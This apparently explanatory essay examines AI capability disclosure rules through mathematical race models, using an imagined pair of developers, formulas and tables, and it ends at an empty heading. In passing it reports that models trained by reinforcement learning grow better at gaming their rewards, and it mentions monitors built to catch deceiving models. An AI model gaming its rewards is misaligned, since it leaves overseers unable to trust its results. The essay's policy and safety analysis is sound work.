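# AI capability disclosure rules and what models of technology races say about them

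## What disclosure rules reveal, to whom, and why a race matters

AI capability disclosure rules are laws, and sometimes voluntary commitments, under which companies that build the most advanced AI systems report what those systems can do and how they keep them safe. Governments have only recently begun to adopt them. The rules are meant to alert officials to dangers they may need to respond to, and to let outside researchers read and check the companies' safety claims.

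Competitors read the reports too. A company that learns it is just behind or just ahead of a rival has a reason to hurry, and it can do so by spending less time on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which competing teams' knowledge of each other's strength can increase the danger. That would make a capability report an information hazard, meaning something that causes harm by making true information known. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model and finds that such knowledge often lowers the danger instead.

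Alder and Birch are two imaginary developers that each want to be first to build a far more powerful AI. Alder's best model is eight weeks ahead of Birch's. Each company plans to spend sixteen weeks testing and repairing its newest model before using it to build the next one. If Birch learns the size of the gap, it can work out that cutting ten weeks of tests would put it ahead. If Alder were a year ahead, Birch would instead learn that no amount of skipped testing could close the gap.

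### Models that only their makers have used

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Its staff often work with stronger models than the ones it has released to the public. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release.

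Safety work accounts for only part of the delay in releasing a model. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lists the other work: filters to catch dangerous requests, a user interface, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal review, and extra training for tasks like making slide decks, which the company's own researchers do not need. Hardly any of this helps to build the next model. Patel therefore expects the leading company to hold back its best models for longer as they become more useful internally. A delay of the same length also hides more capability when progress is faster.

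Estimates of the current gap vary by source and measure. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, to calculate the gap at Anthropic for each day from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 points on the chart's capability index. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so a smaller group may have had it sooner.

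Internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model before or without releasing it, gives the developer a considerable advantage in a race. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, on the months when only OpenAI had its Astra model. He called this "probably our biggest competitive advantage" and said the company brought some of its plans forward by six months.

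The deployment lag is the time between a company building a capability internally and releasing it. Alder and Birch can each try the other's products, but those products show only where the race stood some months ago, so either company can easily miss the other's eight-week lead. The lag matters most for attempts at restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, distinguish racing, which is developing at full speed, from pacing, which is advancing capability only as fast as safety work advances. In their model, a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that stops pacing can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

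### How speed costs safety

Safety work on a frontier model includes testing it for dangerous abilities, looking for signs that training has taught it to cheat or deceive, and building monitors that catch it when it does. This work takes time, staff and computing power that could go into the next model. Some of the techniques that raise capability fastest also add to the safety workload. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests. Mills says that it drives rapid gains, but that models also get better at gaming the rewards as they improve. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security work, the sort of delay a company in a close race would want to avoid.

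*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building very advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race shortens the time available for safety research and takes resources away from it. It also predicts that racing will promote secrecy. If so, developers will most resist disclosure when it is most wanted.

The trade between speed and safety is not absolute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies also compete to be safe. He describes new recruits telling the companies they turned down that they had gone elsewhere because of a particular safety practice, after which those companies took more interest in the practice. He also concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Competition on safety depends on disclosure, since a company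 can only win recruits or customers with a safety practice if they know about it.

### The choices a rule makes

A disclosure rule settles several separate matters, and each affects how much a rival gains from the report. People nevertheless argue about "transparency" as if it were a single quantity that a law could require more or less of.

A report can cover capability, safety practice, speed of development or incidents. If Alder publishes a capability report, its rival Birch learns Alder's position in the race more or less directly. A report on the speed of Alder's research lets Birch estimate where Alder will be next spring. A report on safety practice may calm Birch by confirming that Alder really does test for sixteen weeks, but it can also reveal capability. A company that announces new precautions against helping people build biological weapons has effectively announced a model that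 could help. Incident reports carry a similar risk, because a description of what a model did wrong also shows what it was able to do.

Disclosure rules also differ in who receives the information. Anyone can read a public disclosure, including rivals and researchers. A restricted disclosure goes only to a named recipient, which may be the home government (that of the country where the developer is based) or a third party such as an auditor. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a third-party arrangement in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access, in the first half of 2026, to their most capable internal models and to unpublished facts about how their staff used them. The recipient can also be a foreign state. For example, the United States has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes.

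The timing of a report depends largely on the trigger, the event or threshold that starts the duty to report. The trigger might be an amount of computing power used in training, a release, or an incident. If it is release, Alder's report will describe a model that its own researchers may already have replaced, so the information may be out of date for both officials and Birch. A rule triggered by internal use gives officials a current picture, which also makes the reports more valuable to a competitor who obtains them.

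This conflict has already arisen over how much detail to disclose. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The main result, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis. Readers could not see much of the basis for this result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

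That reason needs closer examination because disclosure can intensify a race in two ways. A rival may gain know-how, such as a training method it can copy, or it may learn only how far ahead or behind it is. Anthropic's stated worry seems to be mostly about know-how, while the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu are entirely about relative position. A redaction that removes every useful technique can still reveal a developer's position, as the published "twice its previous pace" suggests.

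Small differences in wording matter too. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and showed METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. The public wording was therefore defensible, but it left out this uncertainty.

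The last choice is whether anyone checks the disclosures, and the other choices are less useful without checking. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that, although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". As a remedy, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a developer's internal models and records, much as some banking supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff. This kind of access can lead to disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

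### What a race model is

A race model is a mathematical model in which rivals compete to reach a technology first and can gain speed by giving up safety. The modeller decides what the rivals want, can do and know, then calculates what they would choose. In these models "capability" means a rival's strength in the race, whereas in law and in company reports it means what an AI system can do, and one can change without the other.

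The calculation solves for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no rival can gain by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest picturing it as a series of small cuts. Birch drops ten weeks of tests and moves two weeks ahead. Alder drops four and regains the lead by two. Birch then drops another four. The cuts stop when the added risk of disaster from the next one would outweigh the improved odds of winning. The stopping point may not be a good one. If both companies had cut the same number of weeks, Alder would still lead by eight, and the winning model would be less safe.

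The depth of the cuts depends partly on enmity, which is how much a rival loses when another wins safely. At zero, Birch does not mind who builds the new AI so long as it works. At the maximum of one, a safe victory for Alder is as bad for Birch as a disaster. The depth also depends on decisiveness, which is how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. Where luck plays a large part, a two-week lead is not worth giving up ten weeks of tests.

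Disclosure affects what the rivals know, and the models compare three cases. With no information, nobody knows any capability, even their own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers, who knew their staff and money but not how hard the problem was. With private information, each rival knows only its own capability. With public information, every rival knows everyone's capability. "Public" here refers only to the competitors, so a secret exchange of figures between Alder and Birch would create the public information case, while a published report vague enough to hide the gap would not.

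Such a model can give a legislator a list of the conditions under which openness makes rivals more or less careful, and so of the facts worth finding out before writing a rule. These include how close the leading developers are, how much each fears the other's success, and whether a lead of a few weeks would be decisive. These facts have to come from outside the model, and its disaster probabilities come from assumed numbers on an invented scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the rivals in their model are placed in one information case or another. No rival chooses to disclose or spies on another. In a summary of the work for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution readers against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

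These models are also limited as a guide to law because only the racers act in them. They include no regulator who can order a delay and no outside researcher who can find a fault in a published safety case. They therefore leave out much of what people hope to gain from disclosure.

### Alder and Birch under three rules

Suppose a law requires both companies to report the capability of their best internal models. The table shows what people outside Alder learn about its lead, assuming the reports are accurate.

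| Rule | Birch | Home government | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No report | Guesses from released models and rumour | Guesses in the same way | Guess in the same way |
| Confidential report to the home government | Still guesses, unless something leaks | Knows of the eight-week gap | Still guess |
| Public report | Knows of the eight-week gap | Knows of the eight-week gap | Know of it too, foreign developers included |

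With no report, Alder and Birch are in the private information case, which also has dangers. Birch may imagine that Alder is six months ahead and take the risk of skipping tests. Alder is ahead, but if it fears that it is behind, it may cut tests unnecessarily.

A public report corrects those mistakes by disclosing the eight-week gap. Birch now knows that skipping ten weeks of tests would be enough to overtake Alder, and Alder knows that Birch knows. Whether either company acts on this depends on enmity and decisiveness. The report also reaches researchers, customers and journalists, who may press both companies to keep their sixteen weeks of testing.

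Alder and Birch learn nothing about each other from the confidential report, so in a race model it changes nothing by itself. Its value depends on what officials do with it. For instance, they might hold both companies to the full sixteen weeks, which neither would dare to promise alone. But official action can reveal what the report was meant to keep confidential. If the government asks only Alder to hold back a model and Birch hears of it, Birch can guess that Alder has reached something important. If reports are triggered by a level of capability, Birch can guess much the same just from hearing that Alder has filed one. The home government may also be racing another state, in which case the confidential report has gone to one of the competitors in that race.

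## One-shot race models: when knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger

In a one-shot race model, each rival chooses its level of safety once and cannot change it after seeing what competitors do. This is a severe simplification, but it lets us calculate exactly how a rival's choice of safety depends on what it knows. Both the claim that capability disclosure is an information hazard and the best-known reply to it come from models of this kind.

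### The 2013 model

Armstrong and colleagues model a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s always wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' AIs do no harm.

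A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

A team that takes every precaution gives up one point of score, so the maximum μ shows how large the natural differences between teams can be relative to what they can gain by cutting corners. At μ = 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions can overtake any rival that keeps all of its own. At μ = 2, some gaps are too wide to close that way. For Alder and Birch, sixteen weeks of testing are worth one point, so Alder's eight-week lead is half a point.

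With **no information**, every team is in the same position and picks the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team also takes on an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en).

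With **private information**, a team bases its safety level s on its own capability x. When there are two teams, each chooses s = x/(1 + e). A strong team keeps most of its precautions because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team can win only by taking more risks with safety.

With **public information**, the teams' capabilities matter only through the best team's lead over the second, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of a good result if it wins. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The leader picks the highest s at which overtaking is not worthwhile, which is Δ/e. For Alder, this is 0.5 at maximum enmity, or eight of the sixteen weeks of testing. At an enmity of 0.5, Alder can keep all sixteen weeks without being overtaken.

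The table gives the general results. No safety level can exceed 1.

| Information | Safety of the winner | Probability of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Private | x/K, where K = en − e + 1 | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ < K; otherwise Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Public | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) to that |

For two teams, these formulas give the following risks.

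| Maximum capability μ | Enmity e | No information | Private | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

The safety ranking of the columns matters more here than the percentages. Having no information is safest in every row, but the order of private and public information reverses in the second row.

### Close rivals and weak winners

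For example, if the two teams in the first row (μ = 2, maximum enmity) have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.7, the stronger team's choice depends on what it knows. With private information, it knows that it is near the top of the range, so it chooses safety of 0.95, leaving a 5% risk. With public information, it knows that its rival is 0.2 behind, so it cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk is 80%.

Now suppose the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the stronger team knows only its own capability, it fears it may be behind and chooses a safety level of 0.45, so the risk is 55%. If it could also see its rival's capability, it would choose 0.8 and the risk would be 20%.

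So public information is dangerous when the top two teams are close in capability, and private information is dangerous when the winner is weak. The second situation is rarer when μ is large. A weak team can win only if every other team is weak too, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ, while the chance that the top two are close falls only in proportion to 1/μ. This is why the public case looks so much worse in the third row, where μ is 10.

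In the public case, any lead beyond 1 also adds no safety at maximum enmity, because a team with a lead of 1 is already totally safe. At μ = 2 the average lead is two-thirds of a point, so average safety would be two-thirds if safety kept rising with the lead. The cap lowers average safety to 7/12, which gives the 42% risk.

Enmity (e) explains the reversal in the second row. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety in the public case, where the formula divides by e, but raises it by only a third in the private case, where the formula divides by 1 + e. A team that does not much mind losing has little reason to chase a leader it knows is ahead, though a weak team that does not know its rivals' capabilities still takes large risks.

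For two teams, the 2013 formulas therefore give a break-even value of μ, below which public information is safer than private and above which it is more dangerous. This value is about 1.67 at enmity 0.5 and about 1.44 at enmity 0.9. At maximum enmity, public information is never safer. It is as safe as private information up to μ = 1 and more dangerous above that.

Adding teams raises the risk under no information and public information, except where the risk is already zero. Under private information, adding teams can raise or lower the risk, depending on μ. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 56% to 72%. At μ = 5, it falls from 3.0% to 1.3%, because it is unlikely that all five teams are weak.

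### What the headline result rests on

In the 2013 paper's formulas, moving from no information to either private or public information always raises the danger. Whether moving from private to public information raises it further depends on how much capability matters (μ) and on the enmity between teams (e). Readers usually remember only the broader conclusion that more information means more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in the body of the paper. They suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when μ and e are both low, and to lock it up otherwise. They add that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. *AI race*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the hazard more exactly than most summaries do, as the move from no information to either private or public information.

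A disclosure law rarely involves that move. Frontier developers constantly test their own models and cannot forget the results, while the lag before deployment hides their rivals' newest work, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes. The race therefore realistically starts close to the private-information case, and a public report moves it towards the public case, so the zeros in the first column are of little use to a legislator.

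A partial exception is a law that makes a developer run tests it would otherwise have skipped, since the developer may learn something about its own strength from them. In the model, moving from no information to private information raises the risk. This is a weak reason to oppose testing, though, because the model leaves out the possibility that a test finds a fault and someone repairs it.

In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues are more cautious, making the practical lessons depend on whether the results "persist in more realistic models".

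### Adding luck

In the 2013 model any lead wins for certain, however small. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a logistic contest function, a standard formula that turns a lead into a probability of winning. If two rivals have scores k₁ and k₂ after paying for safety, the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 points gives a 60% chance of winning at m = 2, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the 2013 one.

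Adding luck changes the 2013 model's results most in its most dangerous case, where two rivals know they are equally capable. Without luck, both drop all their precautions. With luck, each chooses a safety level of 2/(m·e) in equilibrium, up to the maximum of 1. At an enmity of e = 0.9, this is 0.11 when m is 20 and 0.37 when m is 6. When m is below about 2.2, they keep every precaution because reducing safety would improve their odds of winning too little.

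Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness in the no-information and private-information cases, unless the risk is zero (Proposition 4). For public information, they prove only that the risk is higher at the decisive extreme than at the coin-toss extreme. In their simulations, this risk rises steeply and then falls slightly once m passes 20.

Proposition 5 states that having no information about capabilities is always at least as safe as having private information, while whether private or public information is safer depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. In the paper's main figure, where μ = 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer up to about m = 6, and private information is safer after that. The paper attributes the switch to two opposite effects of openness. Rivals who learn that they are far apart relax, as a state might have done in the missile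 race of the 1950s had it known the true numbers, while rivals who learn that they are close cut corners. The paper argues that the first effect outweighs the second by more when the race is less decisive.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the work written about AI, concludes more strongly that the 2013 hazard "only holds under high decisiveness". This result would be very useful for disclosure policy, because a government could favour publication while the route to powerful AI was uncertain and become more guarded as the route became clear.

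### Checking the switch

Two of the formulas behind this result do not hold up well.

The smaller problem is an error in the condition Emery-Xu and colleagues give for when public information is riskier in a fully decisive race, μ > ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e). At enmity 0.9 the threshold is 2.84. Their figure uses μ = 1.44, so by this condition private information should be riskier at very high m, but the figure shows public information as riskier above m = 6. The 2013 formulas give (e + 1)² instead of the printed (e + 1)³, and even the corrected condition applies only when μ is at least 1 + e. The true break-even at enmity 0.9 is the 1.44 given above, so the figure's settings are almost exactly at the point where the two risks are equal in a fully decisive race, at 49.5% each.

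The larger problem is that the formula for safety under private information gives the wrong answer when μ shrinks to zero. Both rivals then have the same capability and know it, so the three information cases are the same game and must have the same answer. At maximum enmity, the no-information and public formulas both give safety of 2/m, but the private formula gives about 1.39/m, which is 30% lower. The private formula solves a different game, in which each rival knows its own luck before it chooses how careful to be.

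The error makes rivals who know only their own capability look more reckless than they would be. The table compares the published results with a rough numerical solution of the game as the paper describes it. The solution uses six evenly spaced capability levels and the figure's values for μ and enmity.

| Decisiveness m | Private risk, printed formula | Private risk, solved numerically | Public risk |
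| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 36% | about 24% | 31% |
| 7 | 45% | about 38% | 47% |

In these calculations, private information is safer on both sides of m = 6, so there is no switch there. The calculations use a coarse grid of six levels and only two values of m, so the result needs a proper recalculation before anyone treats it as settled. But the limiting test is exact, and it shows that the printed curve for private information is wrong at ordinary values of m.

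This removes much of the formal support for the idea that openness becomes safer than secrecy once luck matters enough. More luck lowers the risk under public information, from 47% at m = 7 to 31% at m = 4, but it lowers the risk under private information by about as much. The 2013 formulas already contain a better-founded case for openness, which applies when enmity is moderate and natural differences in capability are small compared with what a rival can gain by cutting corners.

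### When the loser is dangerous too

Both models so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. That is hard to believe of AI, since a company that comes second keeps running its models. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety. The winner's safety has weight γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's has weight 1 − γ.

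Risk can rise a lot when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. With no information, maximum enmity, μ = 2 and a fully decisive race, two rivals choose total safety if only the winner's safety matters. If both rivals' safety matters equally, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk rises from zero to 50%. Each rival's precautions slow only itself, but part of the benefit goes to the other side when the other side wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect. A second effect is that the losers tend to be the weaker rivals, who took fewer precautions in the hope of winning.

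In their simulations, risk rises in all three information cases as the loser's share grows. *Information in risky technology races*, the authors' summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that policymakers shift more of their attention from weak rivals to strong ones if losers can cause disasters. It suggests sharing safety knowledge with the leader so that it gives up less by taking precautions. A report on safety methods could share such knowledge without revealing anyone's position, at least when the method itself doesn't reveal a capability.

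The danger from a close rival also depends on whether it can use a dangerous technology while it is still behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses states that may deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the states are highly hostile and the follower is fairly close, the follower will deploy early as a gamble. The shared risk then falls if it catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the danger is greatest when the follower draws level.

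### The jump at the finishing line

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, traces the race to the bottom to a single feature of the simplest models, in which the team with the highest score is certain to win. A team just behind the leader can therefore gain the whole prize by giving up a tiny amount of safety. No finite enmity or fear of disaster can outweigh that gain, because the safety it gives up can be as small as the team likes.

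The post derives a rule for the case where a developer's chance of winning rises gradually, rather than suddenly, as it moves resources from safety to speed. The developer should move resources only if the percentage fall in its chance of a safe result, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, is smaller than the share of value it would lose if its rival won instead.

Suppose Birch could raise its chance of winning by 10%, say from 40% to 44%, but only by accepting a 5% fall in its chance of a safe result. The ratio of the fall to the gain is one half, so Birch benefits from cutting corners if it would lose more than half of what its own victory is worth when Alder wins. If Birch would lose only a third, it should keep its tests as they are.

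The last term in the rule depends partly on how careful the rival is. Losing to a reckless Alder is worse for Birch than losing to a cautious one, so confirmation of Alder's sixteen weeks of testing might calm Birch. News that Alder has skipped its tests would have the opposite effect. This suggests that disclosing safety practice could affect a race quite differently from disclosing capability, provided the rival believes the report. The models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu leave out this effect, because in them rivals learn about each other's capability and work out the safety level for themselves.

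A commenter on the post goes further and argues that real races mostly lack such cliffs, because nobody can be sure who will win and the second company to market still earns a good deal. On this view, more information about rivals is probably not a problem. The premise seems reasonable for ordinary commercial products, but the conclusion does not quite follow. Smoothing the cliff reduces the danger of public information, but in the numerical check above it did not make it safer than private information.

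Another commenter rejects the idea of a finishing line and argues that the pressure to cut corners comes from a long series of smaller contests, in which each slightly stronger AI model brings in money and staff for the next round. That describes the AI industry of 2026 fairly well, but a one-shot race model cannot represent a series of contests.

### Is the AI race decisive?

Decisiveness is easy to confuse with the size of the prize. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly a "winner-take-all" contest, in which whoever first reaches key capabilities gets an outsized reward. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. Both claims are mainly about how bad it is to lose, which these models call enmity. They don't establish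 whether a lead of a few weeks is enough to win, which is a question of decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity can be high either because the rivals are already hostile or because the technology would give the winner a large advantage.

To judge how decisive a race is, they suggest looking at the kind of research involved. Decisiveness is low when success requires searching through many ideas, most of which fail, and high when the new technology improves on an existing one. AI has some of both. If adding computing power and data to known methods is enough, the developer with the most of each should arrive first, and the race is decisive. If powerful AI needs a new idea, a smaller rival may find it.

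METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. When AI helps to build its successor, a small lead could grow into a large one, which would make the race more decisive. But the leader gains much less if other developers get a similar boost at about the same time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also propose judging how decisive a race is by what its participants believe. When rivals expect rapid progress and feel sure of the main technical quantities, they probably think that extra effort will bring victory. Early estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the United States could forecast quite accurately when it would have a weapon. Because developers act on their beliefs, a false belief that the race is decisive can lead to the same skipped tests as a true one. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues gave the excitement about language models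 as an example of hype that might do this, because experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. That example has dated badly, but false beliefs can still have this effect.

A more direct test would be to check how long developers have kept the lead. If the developer with the best internal model in one quarter usually still has the best one a year later, leads are durable and m is probably high. If the lead keeps changing hands, luck or catching up plays a larger part. Public releases are a poor guide to who is ahead, because the deployment lag differs between companies and over time. The dates when models entered internal use would be much better.

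Besides decisiveness, someone applying the models would need to know how many weeks a developer could save by skipping its safety work, and how that compares with the usual gap between developers. For Alder and Birch, the saving is sixteen weeks and the gap is eight. No outsider has reliable figures on either for real companies. *Information in risky technology races* recommends testing each modelling assumption against real races, and these two quantities would be a sensible place to start. A home government could collect them in confidence from several developers and work out how close and how decisive the race is before deciding how much of the information to publish.

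## Models of races over time: when observation lets rivals slow down

A real technology race lasts for months or years, and news keeps arriving between decisions. If Alder slows down and Birch sees it, Birch can slow down too. If Birch has promised to slow down and hasn't, Alder can notice and speed up again. Birch knows this in advance, so it has less to gain from breaking its promise.

In the one-shot models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, rivals choose only once, so they can't respond to what they later see each other do. Models that let rivals act again tend to find that observation helps them slow down. How much it helps depends on how quickly rivals learn what the others are doing and how much they themselves would lose in a disaster.

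### Stopping in plain sight

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop technology at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that has stopped cannot start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes, depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits with no risk of disaster.

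Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has just stopped compares the percentage by which another month of development would raise its profits with the probability that it would wipe out all its future profits. Once the risk is as large as the percentage gain, the firm does best to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology doesn't advance beyond this point in any equilibrium. Alder can safely stop there without a treaty or even a promise, because Birch will see it stop, find that going on alone isn't worth the risk, and stop as well.

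Both firms would do better if they stopped together somewhat below the ceiling, because each ignores the profits its own progress takes from the other. The race also always goes at least as far as a firm with no serious competitor would have taken the technology.

### Late news and doubtful rivals

The outcome is worse when news of a stop arrives late. The firm that stops first loses customers to a rival that keeps racing because it hasn't noticed, and the risk of disaster continues. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster eventually happens.

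In the paper's main example, the break-even rate of detection is rα/(λ − α + β), where r is the discount rate, λ is the hazard, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the break-even rate is 1/15. If the unit of time is a year, detection at that rate takes fifteen years on average. If the average delay is any shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They still overshoot the ceiling because each would rather stop second, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

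The fifteen-year standard is easy to meet only because the technology in the example is so dangerous. It has a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of development, so firms need little encouragement to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm be unsure whether its rival is rational. With some probability, the rival is a type that will never stop, whatever it sees. They define trust as the odds that the rival is rational.

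| Trust | Equilibria |
| --- | --- |
| Low | Nobody ever stops |
| Middle | Rational firms may stop at once, or may never stop |
| High | Rational firms can stop at once, and the chance that two of them race forever has an upper limit that falls with the square of the odds |

Faster detection has an odd effect here because rational firms can coordinate in two ways. They can stop together on an expected date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow.

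Faster detection undermines stopping together. Birch can continue past the joint stopping date and stop only when it has confirmed that Alder did. This strategy serves Birch poorly if confirmation takes years, because its own development prolongs the risk, but it has little downside if confirmation takes weeks. Alder can reason the same way, and then neither stops. However, faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner.

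The net effect of faster detection depends on how fast it is. With the same numbers as before and trust odds of 0.09, stopping together is an equilibrium until the detection rate reaches 0.43, an average delay of about 2.3 years. From that rate up to 1.79, an average delay of nearly seven months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still. In this example, a disclosure rule that cut the delay from three years to one would therefore remove the chance of an early stop, and cutting it further to three months would restore that chance.

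This is a reason to avoid half-measures, but only when trust between firms is very low. Odds of 0.09 mean that each firm gives the other only about an 8% chance of being rational. Once that chance is above about 12%, the harmful band disappears and faster detection leads straight from the middle zone to the high one. At odds of 0.09, even with instant detection, the chance that two rational firms race forever could be as high as 30%.

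Two assumptions matter a good deal when applying these results to AI. The first is that stopping is permanent. If firms can restart, as AI companies can, Fudenberg and Koh expect the ceiling to fail, because threats to resume could sustain either an earlier stop or a longer race. The second is that the danger ends when development does. If finished models stay dangerous in use, firms are restrained by the growth of the hazard rather than its level. A uniformly higher hazard then prolongs the race, because firms that already face severe risk have less of a future to protect.

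### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop both assumptions. Each of two firms chooses a speed between zero and one and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed. Disaster can occur only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and then it can occur even during a pause. Racing means moving at speed one, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

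When the hazard λ is the same everywhere above the threshold, a short comparison gives the main result. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β and it bears the hazard λ. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but nobody bears any hazard. Pacing is therefore at least as good for both of them when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Now suppose that Birch will race no matter what. If Alder, level with the threshold, slows to g for a while, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and escapes the hazard λ. Slowing down pays even against a determined racer when

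λ > (1 − g)α.

The two firms cannot keep pacing in any equilibrium below the lower cutoff, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Observation matters most in this middle region, where a simple strategy is enough to keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as both have paced, and races forever once either has raced. The threat to race is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

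The bargain is more complicated when one firm is ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it draws level, while the leader stays at the threshold and lets it catch up. If Alder is eight weeks of full-speed work ahead and paces at half speed, Birch needs sixteen weeks to catch up. Alder gives up its lead in exchange for a safe future, which makes sense only if Birch will slow down once it catches up. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that will keep racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. The leader therefore races, because slowing down would reduce its payoff by about 1.5%.

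Timing explains only part of the contrast with the one-shot results. The models also differ in what a losing team still has to lose. At maximum enmity in the 2013 model, it has nothing left to protect. In both models by Fudenberg and Koh, the firm in second place still earns money, which it would lose in a disaster. A state that saw second place as ruin would be harder to restrain than the firms in those models, however well it could observe its rival.

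### How long a secret lead can last

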